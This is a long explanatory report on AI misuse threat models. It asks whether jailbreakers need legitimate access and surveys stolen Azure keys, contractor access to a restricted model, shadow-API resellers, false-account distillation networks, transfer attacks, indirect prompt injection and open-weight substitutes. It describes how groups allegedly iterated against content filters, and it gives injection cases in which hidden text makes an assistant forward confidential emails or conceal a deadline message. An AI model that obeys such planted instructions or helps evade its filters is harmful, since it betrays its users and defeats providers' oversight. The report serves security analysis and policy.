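# Do jailbreakers need legitimate access? Access, account controls and the threat model for AI misuse

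## What does an attacker need in order to jailbreak a model?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce content their developers want to prevent, from working malware to advice on chemical weapons. As safeguards, developers train the models to refuse certain requests, and many also put separate filters around them. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to produce what those safeguards are meant to block.

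Most of the strongest models run on the provider's computers or those of a cloud partner. People use these hosted models through an app or an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Hosting gives the provider another defence, because it can decide who may send requests, how many, and under what name. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control, because anyone can download the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and run it on their own machines.

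How much safety a provider gains from controlling access depends on whether attackers need its permission. Strictly, they do not, because a jailbreak requires a way to send text to the model and wording that works, and an account in good standing is only one way to send text.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Suppose a publisher builds a quiz app on a language model and instructs the model never to reveal an answer before the player has guessed. A player asks for the capital of Mongolia, and the model refuses to tell him. If he then gets the answer by claiming to be proofreading the answer sheet, he has jailbroken the model. The jailbreak is narrow if it works only for that question, and universal if pasting the same claim in front of any question in the quiz produces the answer every time.

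The difference between narrow and universal jailbreaks has already mattered in policy. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing by Ben Hayum for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text draws out prohibited answers across many requests, even in unrelated fields. Hayum wrote it after a dispute over how broad a jailbreak was. In June 2026 Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5, and within days US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it. Anthropic described the finding as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The Commerce Department nevertheless barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic cut off public access.

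Testers need a stricter definition of a universal jailbreak than one that works on "many requests". *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by Anthropic staff on the company's filters, reports that red-teamers (people who play the attacker in a test) spent more than 1,700 hours on eight prohibited questions. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to get answers to all eight that were about as detailed as an unprotected model's, and nobody found one. CNAS adds that the testers did find narrower jailbreaks, and that in April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The institute tests models in partnership with their developers, so its staff presumably did not have to worry about losing their accounts, and the six-hour figure is little guide to how long a stranger could have kept access while looking.

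Official definitions of "jailbreak" differ on whether it includes altering the model itself. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US standards agency NIST, treats a jailbreak as something the model's primary user does by prompting. *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in the American non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, also covers changing a model's parameters or removing its safety mechanisms. It is better to keep such changes separate, because altering parameters requires control of the model, whereas writing a jailbreak requires only the ability to send it text.

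### The path of a request

A request to a well-defended hosted model passes through roughly these points before the user gets an answer. The order varies by provider, and not every provider has all of them.

1. The sender shows that an account stands behind the request. A person signs in to an app. A program sends an API key, a secret string that identifies the paying customer.
2. The provider's servers compare the account's recent traffic with its rate limit, a cap on how many requests it may send in a given time.
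3. An input classifier, an automated system separate from the model, scores the incoming text and blocks it if the score is too high.
4. The model processes the text. Its training may lead it to refuse.
5. An output classifier inspects the answer and can block it before the user sees it.
6. The provider keeps a log. If a classifier or monitor has marked the request as suspicious, the log carries a flag, and staff or other software can come back to it later and ban the account.

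The classifiers have changed more than any other part of this path. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes two, one for inputs and one for outputs. In the later *Constitutional Classifiers++* system, light classifiers screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to a heavier one, and some of the screening relies on simple probes of the model's internal state. Anthropic reports that this system uses a fortieth of the compute of its baseline classifier and refuses 0.05% of production traffic. The reduction matters because a provider without enough compute for full screening has to leave some requests unscreened.

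Stacking filters means that a harmful request has to get past several systems. This helps less if the systems share weaknesses, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that a detection system may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors. They also count logging and bans as defences, and think that vetting users or verifying their identity may make both more effective. They think limiting the number of queries may also make attacks harder, though it can interfere with legitimate uses.

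Accounts, rate limits and logs apply to the sender, while classifiers and trained refusals apply to the text. A jailbreak targets the safeguards on the text, so it doesn't raise a rate limit or erase a log entry. A stolen API key gets an attacker past the sign-in, but the classifiers stay just as strict unless the provider has loosened them for that customer. An attacker on a hosted model therefore has two problems to solve, and may be able to solve only one.

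### What a threat model has to state

Whether a safeguard is good enough depends on whom it has to stop. Security engineers state their assumptions about the attacker in a threat model. For jailbreaks, it should cover the attacker's goal, knowledge, access, budget and willingness to be identified.

What an attacker needs depends partly on their goal. Vassilev and colleagues divide attackers' goals into disrupting a service, corrupting its output, extracting private information and, for generative models in particular, "misuse enablement", which means getting round the restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use. Most jailbreaks fall under misuse enablement, where the amount of help the attacker wants makes a large difference. An attacker who wants a single paragraph may need to succeed only once, so a ban the next morning comes too late, but one who wants weeks of help with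 a difficult project has to keep succeeding while the logs of their activity grow.

Security researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how it works and learns by sending inputs and observing the outputs. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as a model's architecture but not its parameters. NIST's taxonomy describes black-box attacks as the most practical, because they use the interfaces available to ordinary users, and gives worst-case testing as the main reason to study white-box attacks.

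Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. NIST's definition of white-box knowledge includes the training data, which the developer of an open-weight model may well keep private. Yet NIST also describes access to open-weight models as white-box, and MITRE equates white-box with full access to the weights and black-box with query access. The looser usage causes few problems for jailbreaks, as long as the threat model treats knowledge and access separately. For example, a former employee who remembers how the classifiers were built but has only an ordinary public account has a lot of knowledge and very little access.

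An attacker can also use a working jailbreak that someone else has published, without understanding why it succeeds and with almost no research budget. CNAS wants officials to judge each published jailbreak partly by how many people could obtain or reproduce it.

Standard taxonomies neglect an attacker's budget and willingness to be identified. NIST sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Money and time come up only in passing, as when Vassilev and colleagues note that evaluations may miss weaknesses open to people with "more time, resourcing, or luck". But rate limits and bans target the attacker's budget, and identity checks target the wish to stay anonymous. A researcher hoping for a reward will put her name to a jailbreak, while a would-be poisoner probably won't, although he may not care about being identified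 if he expects to finish before anybody reads the log, or if he lives where no police force will act on it. A threat model that omits budget and willingness to be identified can't be used to judge what account controls are worth.

### How NIST and MITRE classify access

Vassilev and colleagues list four capabilities that someone attacking a generative model may have. With query access, the attacker can send inputs and receive outputs. Some interfaces also let the user adjust how random the output is or see the probabilities behind each word. With resource control, the attacker can change documents or web pages that the model will take in while it works for someone else. With model control, the attacker can change the model's parameters, either on a downloaded copy or through a fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a hosted model further on their own examples. With training data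 control, the attacker can plant material in the data the model learns from. A planted phrase can later act as a universal jailbreak, though someone still has to send it to the model.

This scheme classifies attackers by what they can do, regardless of whether they have permission. A paying customer and a thief using that customer's key both have query access.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), the catalogue that contains the jailbreak entry, comes closer to addressing permission. Its July 2026 edition lists four ways of reaching a model: through the API, through a product that contains the model, through the physical surroundings from which a system collects its data, and through full possession of the model. MITRE grades the first two as "realized" and the others as "demonstrated". The entry for the API route, *AI Model Inference API Access*, defines it as "legitimate access to the inference API".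 Separate entries cover the abuse of other people's credentials. *Valid Accounts* covers their passwords and API keys, and *Application Access Token* covers stolen tokens that stand in for a login.

MITRE also points out in its entry on API access that many applications run on the same few models and so share their weaknesses. An attacker can look for a jailbreak through an ordinary, authorized account and then use it on another company's product without permission.

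### Permission and reach

The word "access" can mean two things. Authorised access is permission from the provider, under its terms, to use a model. Technical access is the ability to get input to the model, with or without permission.

An attacker needs only technical access to jailbreak a model. The model responds to the text it receives, and the same text has the same effect whether the person who typed it has a contract, a stolen password or no account at all. Permission to use the model makes access easier and more reliable, and it lets the provider know whom to look for afterwards, but it doesn't make the jailbreak more effective. However, a provider may apply looser safeguards to some accounts, which gives attackers a reason to steal access to those accounts in particular.

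American law leaves room for the objection that every jailbreaker is unauthorised by definition, since nobody has permission to jailbreak a model. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to "exceed authorized access", but EFF's *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025) criticises it for not explaining what these terms mean. An article in Lawfare argues that a user who knowingly gets round the code that marks off forbidden content should count as having gained access without authorisation, much like someone who gets round a login screen. It acknowledges that courts might see such content limits as a speed bump rather than a real barrier. Prosecutors have also grown more cautious about cases that rest on a website's terms alone. The law firm WSGR reports that Justice Department policy now limits such cases, following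 the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*.

For a threat model, the legal answer matters less than whether the provider granted the person an account, because an account gives the provider a name and a contract to act on. A customer who breaks the terms has misused authorised access, whereas someone using a stolen key never had authorised access, and the provider can do much less about them.

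### Seven positions

The table lists the positions an attacker can have relative to the provider. "Insider or contractor" means someone who has access because they work for the provider. The last row covers anyone with a copy of the model's parameters.

| Attacker's position | Authorised? | Meets the provider's classifiers? | Identifiable? | Bannable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account in one's own name | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
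| Account in a false name | On paper only | Yes | Only through traces such as payments | The account, yes; the person can return |
| Stolen credential | No | Yes | The owner, yes; the thief, seldom | The key, yes; the thief, no |
| Reseller's customer | Only if the reseller has permission to resell | Usually | By the reseller, if by anyone | Only through the reseller |
| Insider or contractor | Yes, for the job | Depends on the internal system | Yes | Yes |
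| Author of text the model reads | No | Yes, in the reader's session | Seldom | No account to ban |
| Holder of the weights | Not needed | No | No | No |

A provider has the most control over people it has authorized to use its model. It can identify and cut off a customer who opened an account honestly or a contractor on its payroll. Someone who uses a stolen account or buys access through a reseller reaches the same model and usually faces the same classifiers, but the log shows somebody else's account. Classifiers therefore cover more of the cases in the table than bans do.

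A reseller, a company that sells access to another company's model, may pool many customers' traffic under one account. The provider then sees activity from many people where it expects one, and banning the account blocks all of them. An insider may work with an internal version of the model that has no classifiers around it. In that case, the attacker in the table whose identity is best known also faces the weakest filters.

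One unusual kind of attacker writes instructions into a web page or an email and waits for someone else's assistant to read them. This is called indirect prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues reserve the word "jailbreak" in their glossary for the primary user's own prompts, but they note that this attacker can use the same methods. The primary user is often the victim, and the victim's account appears in the provider's log.

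An attacker who has a model's weights can run it without sending requests to the provider. He has no account to lose, and only his hardware limits how fast he can query the model. MITRE notes that an attacker with a full copy of the model can prepare and test attacks offline, where defenders will find it hard to detect him.

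## How do attackers reach a hosted model without permission?

Where anyone can open an account, a jailbreaker has little reason to break in. He can sign up and have authorised access until the provider notices what he is doing and withdraws it.

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), part of a lawsuit over stolen access to the company's Azure OpenAI Service, describes how customers normally get access as well as the theft. The service lets customers run OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. New customers give a name, a location and contact details, and accept terms that forbid bypassing technical limits or renting the service out. Microsoft also sets eligibility criteria, so Azure is stricter than a service open to anyone.

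A customer who breaks these terms doesn't usually lose access at once. Software looks for patterns in what the classifiers detect, such as how often a customer's prompts contain harmful content and how severe it is. Microsoft's staff may then review the flagged material. If they confirm enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem. Microsoft may suspend access if the customer fails to fix it, or if the abuse is severe or keeps recurring. The customer remains authorised until then. Reviewers can open only flagged material, so a jailbreak that the classifiers miss may never start the process.

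An attacker may still prefer another way to get access because they don't want to pay or put their name to an account, because the provider doesn't serve their country or sell the model they want, or because they need more traffic than one account allows. Lawsuits, press reports and company posts show people getting around all of these obstacles, but they don't show how many jailbreakers do this.

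### Stolen keys

An Azure API key is a string of 52 random letters and numbers, far too long to guess. But the server accepts it from whoever sends it, so anyone who obtains a customer's key can use the models at that customer's expense.

In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that some customers' keys were being used to generate images that its rules prohibit. It investigated and concluded that thieves had taken the keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft's complaint says that exactly how the thieves obtained all the keys is unknown. Its blog post about the case, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, is more definite and says that the group scraped exposed credentials from public sources.

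Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's post, it consisted of creators, who wrote the software, providers, who adapted it and supplied it to others, and users. The providers often offered several tiers of service at different prices and gave buyers detailed instructions for making prohibited images. Buyers didn't need to program. They typed a description into a simple interface, and a relay server sent the request to Microsoft with a stolen key. Microsoft alleges that the defendants made thousands of harmful images, including, according to its filings, sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

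It is hard to tell how many people bought access. Microsoft published an email to its lawyers in which the sender claimed that one relay had over 3,500 users, but several of the emails the lawyers received came from suspected members of the group who were trying to blame each other. The complaint is Microsoft's account of events. The court granted Microsoft a preliminary injunction, but that is not a final ruling that the allegations are true.

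Microsoft's filters still applied to requests made with the stolen keys. By default, Azure rewrites every prompt for its image model to make it safer, and the filters can reject a prompt or withhold the image. Microsoft alleges that the group's software tried to prevent the rewriting and alerted users when the filters rejected a prompt, while the relay server logged the rejections. According to the complaint, the defendants used this feedback to find ways around the filters.

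The group therefore had to steal access and bypass the safeguards in separate steps. Like any jailbreaker with a paid account, it had to use trial and error to find wording that worked, but the victims paid for the failed attempts.

In this case, Microsoft sued seven users whose names it did not know, and it accuses four of them of making prohibited images. The other three, who appear to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, allegedly used the stolen access but don't seem to have made anything that broke Microsoft's terms. These three seem to have stolen the service without jailbreaking it. Jailbreaking doesn't require theft either, since a paying customer can do it.

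Microsoft's legal claims follow the same division. Its claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act alleges that the defendants got in without authorisation, since only those who can authenticate as licensed customers may use the service. Microsoft raises the evasion of its content filters separately, under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing technical measures that protect copyrighted works, including software. Because the defendants had allegedly used other people's keys, Microsoft could bring its computer-fraud claim without settling whether getting past a content filter counts as unauthorised access.

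Some keys would be more useful to a jailbreaker than others. Microsoft gives only approved customers full control over content filtering. It also lets some customers with sensitive data turn off abuse monitoring, and then stores none of their prompts or outputs. A thief who had such a customer's key could face weaker filters and leave less evidence. The complaint does not allege that Storm-2139 had a key of this kind.

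Microsoft found the theft because of the content the thieves were making. The three users who made nothing prohibited would have been harder to notice this way, because their activity might have appeared only as unexplained charges to a customer. A thief who jailbreaks a model is therefore more likely to lose the stolen key than one who only wants free use.

Microsoft says the group would have kept using the stolen keys beyond September 2024 if the company had not invalidated and replaced them. It dates the alleged fraud from 26 July to at least 17 September, so the group apparently kept some access for more than seven weeks after Microsoft first noticed the problem. The complaint does not give the date each key stopped working, and some may have stopped much sooner.

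Microsoft filed the lawsuit later, in December 2024, and it mainly helped identify the people involved. A court order let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on. Members then began to accuse one another, and some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. By the time it amended its complaint in February 2025, Microsoft had named four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations, and it was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors.

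Microsoft's staff and outside lawyers spent months identifying a handful of people. Microsoft told the court that the defendants would probably start again if they got more keys. The complaint also says one of them had built a version of the relay for Google's cloud, with what looked like stolen Google credentials.

### Access through a contractor

A stolen customer key gives access only to models that the customer can use. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic instead gave it to launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations for defensive work.

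Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

Anthropic confirmed much less than that. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that the company was looking into a report of unauthorised access through one of its third-party vendor environments, the systems of an outside firm that works with it. Anthropic said it had found no breach beyond that environment and no damage to its own systems. The article quotes no admission that outsiders had used Mythos, and the company's statement did not cover how anyone had got in or for how long.

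The other details come from Bloomberg, which relied on a person who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal and on documentation that its reporters saw. The Next Web adds that the group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. It also relays claims that an employee of an Anthropic contractor had helped, and that the group worked out where the model was hosted from how Anthropic had labelled earlier models. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says the group used information from an earlier leak at Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI models. It adds that the group reportedly still had access and had not used the model for cyberattacks.

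Both of these articles credit Bloomberg, so they don't independently confirm each other. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* gives a slightly different account, in which the contractor's employee opened the model up to colleagues. A live demonstration is good evidence that somebody in the group could use Mythos that day. It is much weaker evidence of when the access began, and it can't show what the group had done with the model before, for which the only source is the group's own account.

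In late April 2026 the investigation was still open, and Anthropic had announced no findings. If Bloomberg's account is right, the group kept its access for at least two weeks. Perhaps nobody had noticed, or somebody had noticed but had not yet managed to shut the group out. Anthropic's reference to "a report" of unauthorised access fits the first explanation, but it would also be a natural way to answer a journalist's question.

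None of this reporting describes a jailbreak. Attackers need one when anyone can use a model but safeguards limit its answers. If the developer instead protects the model by choosing its users, access may be the harder part, and someone who gets in may be able to do a good deal of harm with requests the model would answer anyway. It is unclear how many of the forum members' requests Mythos Preview would have refused. A partner looking for flaws in its own software and an intruder looking for flaws in someone else's could send very similar requests.

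Restricting a model to selected organisations still leaves many individuals with access. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access to Mythos, and that a leak "was bound to happen". His estimate is plausible, although the reported leak came through a contractor rather than one of those companies. Lindner also said that China must already have breached the model, but he offered no evidence beyond the forum's apparent success.

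A contractor's employee is hard to classify in a threat model because he has permission to use some of the developer's systems but works on another firm's computers and answers to its managers. The Next Web describes the incident as a failure of the vendor's security as much as of Anthropic's control over its model. Anthropic can set conditions for its contractors and cut them off, but it depends on them to notice when an employee gives other people access.

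### Unofficial resellers

Other people want a model that is on sale but hard for them to buy. It may be too expensive, or the provider may not accept their means of payment or serve their country. Resellers meet this demand, many of them without the provider's permission.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited unofficial resellers, which they call shadow APIs. They counted a service as a shadow API if it sold access to a company's proprietary models using its own credentials or credits, bypassed the company's regional limits, and did not document how customers' requests reached the model. They excluded official cloud partners, services that disclose their routing, and software that runs on the customer's own key.

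Zhang and colleagues searched for shadow APIs in the code that accompanies academic papers. Starting from two 2024 conferences, they found 2,113 papers with public code and identified 92 projects that used language models through an API. Of those, 21 used at least one shadow API. They then looked for other code that called the same services, and repeated the search until they found no new ones. This turned up 17 services, which appeared in 187 papers.

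Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid company registration. Four had closed by the time the paper was finished. Searching conference papers favours services popular with researchers, most of them at institutions in places such as China where the official APIs are restricted. The search would be unlikely to find a business like Storm-2139, whose buyers wanted prohibited images. Zhang and colleagues do not treat using a shadow API as misconduct in itself.

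Zhang and colleagues tested three of the 17 services in depth between September and December 2025. They tried eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on each, for a total of 24 combinations of service and model. To find out which model was really answering, they used fingerprinting, which involves sending chosen questions and comparing the replies with those of known models.

In 11 of the 24 cases, the replies were closest to those of a different model from the one on sale. All three services offered GPT-5, for example, but at two of them the replies most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. In some mismatches, the customer may have received a better model than advertised. One service's GPT-5-mini looked more like the full GPT-5. In three other cases, the model appeared to be the right one, but its replies were unusually far from the official version's.

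Fingerprinting can misidentify a model. Zhang and colleagues tested it on six of their own set-ups, where they knew which model was running. It was right 96% of the time and wrongly flagged an honest set-up 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 tests should produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so error alone is unlikely to explain 11 mismatches. But a real reseller may alter prompts or switch between models in ways the six set-ups did not cover.

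Resellers that supplied the right model did not always deliver its full performance. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity check at all three resellers, yet its accuracy on a set of medical exam questions fell from about 84% through Google's own API to about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers saved money by reducing how much the model reasons before it answers. Price did not predict quality, at least in this small sample.

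Zhang and colleagues compared how easily three of the models could be jailbroken through the official APIs and through the resellers. They tried four published jailbreaks and had another model score the harmfulness of the answers. With one jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through Google's API but only about 0.67 through the resellers. With another, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 through the official API and 0.04 through one reseller, both close to zero.

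The audit therefore gives little reason to think that these resellers systematically remove safeguards. Gemini's lower scores may reflect poorer answers, since a model that does badly on medical questions may also be worse at giving harmful help. A buyer whose reseller substitutes an open-weight model avoids the provider's filters but does not reach the model he paid for.

Customers can't see how a reseller gets its access. It might use an ordinary account and break the terms by reselling, or it might use stolen keys, as Storm-2139 allegedly did. It might also open accounts under false pretences, which some resellers do on a very large scale.

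### False accounts in bulk

Anthropic does not offer commercial access to its model Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Yet Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

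The companies wanted Claude's answers as training data. Training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation, and AI developers routinely do it with their own models. Distillation is not jailbreaking. One prompt of the kind Anthropic describes asks for careful, data-driven analysis, which any customer might want. Anthropic objected to who was asking and to the purpose and scale of the requests. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether Claude's safeguards can withstand a jailbreak, and more about whether a provider can keep out people it has decided not to serve.

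Well-organised groups appear to be difficult for a provider to keep out. Anthropic says companies seeking training data bought access to its models from proxy services, which ran large networks of false accounts on Anthropic's API and on other companies' cloud platforms. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the requests for training data with those of unrelated customers, which made them harder to detect.

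Spreading the work out also made each account less conspicuous. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts averages roughly 700 per account, which would not necessarily look strange for a busy customer. Anthropic does not say how evenly the networks divided the traffic or how long each account lasted.

Anthropic found that fraudsters most often exploited its routes for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, and it has since tightened verification for all three.

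Anthropic had more success identifying who was behind the accounts. It matched IP addresses and request metadata, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity on their own platforms. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and Anthropic says it traced them to specific researchers. The metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff.

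Customers sometimes still had access after they were identified. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, so it evidently still had access. Anthropic may have had reasons to watch before acting, but it does not explain the timing in its post.

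These are one company's claims about its competitors, and Anthropic uses them to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, which it already supported. It gives totals and describes its methods, but does not publish the account records an outsider would need to check the claims. It also does not say how many accounts it had banned, so readers cannot tell from the post what share of fraudulent customers the bans caught.

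According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint to the House Select Committee on China, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs. OpenAI also competes with DeepSeek, but its complaint makes it less likely that the problem was limited to Anthropic's sign-up process.

An individual jailbreaker can buy access from a proxy network that runs thousands of accounts, which he would rarely need or be able to afford himself. The network would mix his requests with unrelated traffic, and if the provider banned the account they came from, the network could move him to another.

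### Who pays, who is identified and who gets banned

The routes differ in what the provider can learn from an account and what a ban achieves. The entries for contractors are partly inferred, because the reports on Mythos do not cover billing or whether anyone lost access.

| Route | Who gets the provider's bill? | Whom can the provider identify? | Whom does a ban affect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account in one's own name | The jailbreaker | The jailbreaker | The jailbreaker |
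| Stolen key | The customer who owns the key | The customer at once; the thief only after an investigation | The thief, and the customer until a new key arrives |
| Contractor's access | Probably the contractor or the developer | The contractor; perhaps the employee; the employee's friends only with luck | The contractor, and anyone using its access |
| Unofficial reseller | The reseller, or the victim if the reseller uses stolen keys | The account holder; seldom the buyer | Every customer who shares the account |
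| False accounts in bulk | Whoever supplies the payment method | An invented customer at first; sometimes the real one, through technical data | Whoever is using that account, until the network replaces it |

A customer whose account is stolen may notice the charges and complain to the provider, even if the thief never triggers a classifier. Resellers and networks of false accounts are less likely to be exposed this way. If they pay their bills, no customer loses money, and the provider has to find the problem itself.

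A ban can also hurt the wrong people. Microsoft could limit the harm to its customers because it knew who owned the stolen keys and could issue new ones. When a provider closes a reseller's account, many of the customers who lose access may have wanted only a cheaper way to use the model, even though they broke the provider's access rules. A jailbreaker among them loses no more than they do and can go to another reseller.

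## What can an attacker do without any account on the target model?

An attacker who uses a stolen key, a reseller or a false account still sends requests through somebody's account with the provider. Other methods let him avoid sending most or all of those requests. He can prepare a jailbreak on another model and use the target only at the end, or leave instructions where someone else's assistant will read them. He can also switch to an open-weight model, or steal the weights of the model he wants.

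### Transfer attacks

Finding a jailbreak usually takes many failed attempts, and on a hosted model each failure may leave a flag in the provider's log. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes those attempts on a model he runs himself, where no provider can see them, and sends only the finished jailbreak to the target. He still needs access to the target, but only briefly, so a borrowed account or a few requests bought from a reseller may be enough, even if the provider bans the account the next day.

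Transfer is possible because different models often react to the same input in similar ways. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the security specialist Eric Rescorla (2026) gives the example of systems that recognise faces or weapons, where an image that an attacker has tuned to fool one system will in many cases fool another that does a similar job. For language models, *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) defines a transferable jailbreak as one that was optimised for one model and also draws harmful behaviour from a different one.

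In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues showed that jailbreaks could transfer from open-weight models to commercial chatbots. They had full access to some open-weight models and searched automatically for strings of text that stopped those models refusing. Some of the strings also worked on hosted models whose parameters they had never seen. Later researchers got similar results with other automated methods, and some used small models as stand-ins for large ones.

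Jailbreaks developed on another model now seem to work poorly against the best-defended hosted models. *JailBound* (2026) describes jailbreaks built on Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open-weight model from Alibaba, and then tried on many others. On four of Meta's smaller Llama models, they succeeded between 24% and 50% of the time on average. Success rates were lowest on the hosted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, with Google's Gemini models in between. The most aggressive prompts for Qwen did worse on every target than a second set chosen differently, perhaps because they exploited quirks specific to Qwen.

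An open-weight model can stand in for the target model, but the attacker also has to get past the provider's classifiers. He has no copy of them to practise on, and they may block a prompt that worked on the stand-in. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) states that no earlier public work had reported a successful automated attack on Anthropic's classifier-protected models for the requests those classifiers are meant to stop. The attack in that paper succeeded, but only after a very large number of queries to the target system, which a transfer attack is supposed to avoid.

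Criminals may have working attacks that were never published, since they have no reason to write them up. Attackers can also reuse a jailbreak that somebody else found with more access. Another option is to develop a jailbreak on an open-weight model and transfer it to the target, but on current evidence this is not the most promising approach against the best-defended providers.

### Indirect prompt injection

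In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker doesn't have to contact the provider, because he puts his instructions in a web page, email or file that an authorised user's assistant reads.

Rescorla traces the weakness to the way language models receive the user's request and the document as a single stream of text. Markers separate the two, but they don't reliably stop the model from treating part of the document as an instruction. In 2025 a researcher found 18 scientific papers with hidden instructions for any AI reviewer to give a positive review. It is unclear whether the instructions worked.

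Suppose a company's assistant reads an invoice containing hidden instructions and forwards confidential emails to an attacker. The provider's log shows the company's account and a session that one of its employees started. If the provider bans the account, the company loses its assistant, and the attacker can send the same invoice to another company. Even a strict identity check on the company would not help the provider identify whoever wrote the invoice. The log might contain the text of the invoice and perhaps a return address, which would give investigators a starting point.

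*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that measured how often such attacks work. The team came from the security company Gray Swan AI, several model developers, and the British and American government AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models.

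The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In each, an assistant was partway through an ordinary task, and the contestant controlled one piece of text the assistant was about to read. In one scenario, a user asked for a summary of urgent emails, and the contestant wrote a marketing email that had to make the assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the assistant took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no hint that anything had gone wrong. One automated judge checked the action and another scored the reply.

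About 3% of attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants beat Gemini at least once in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Opus in 13. One contestant's template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

These percentages include all the failures of people who were still experimenting, so they are a poor guide to how often an attacker would succeed with a text that already works. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same model, the attacks on Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. But contestants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A real attacker would have to guess much of this, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound for attacks that get only one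 turn. They also switched off most models' step-by-step reasoning, which may have made some models easier to attack.

The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists further rounds of the competition up to August 2026. It also mentions a large bug bounty for injections against assistants as companies deploy them, which should show how much of the attackers' success came from the artificial set-up.

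Dziemian and colleagues also tested transfer by rerunning 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked 25% to 64% of the time on weaker models but never on Claude Opus 4.5. Only 44 attacks had succeeded against Opus, but between 44% and 81% of them worked on each of the other models. Contestants could reuse on one model what they had learnt on another, so the true transfer rates may be lower.

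An attacker who practises only on a weak open-weight model may find no attacks that work on the strongest hosted models. To find attacks that work widely, he would do better to practise on a strong model, which requires access to one. An ordinary paid account would be enough, and he could use it to attack his own test inbox, which looks much like security research.

Injection lets an attacker use whatever powers the victim has given the assistant, such as reading files, sending messages or spending money. Someone who wants help making a weapon gains little by hiding his question in a stranger's email, because the model's reply goes to the stranger.

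Because the account belongs to the victim, defenders need measures other than account controls. A provider's classifiers can inspect documents as well as prompts. Rescorla advises companies to assume that the model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do, for example by giving it fewer powers. He points out that this can stop an assistant from sending out private files but not from giving a bad paper a good review.

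### Open-weight substitutes

An attacker may not care which model he uses. In *Jailbreaking*, a post from a security research group at the Belgian university KU Leuven, Van hamme argues that attackers choose the easiest option, which is often an open model. An attacker who jailbreaks a hosted model has to adapt whenever the provider improves its defences, but he only has to remove the refusals from a downloaded model once, or he can download a copy that others have already stripped of them.

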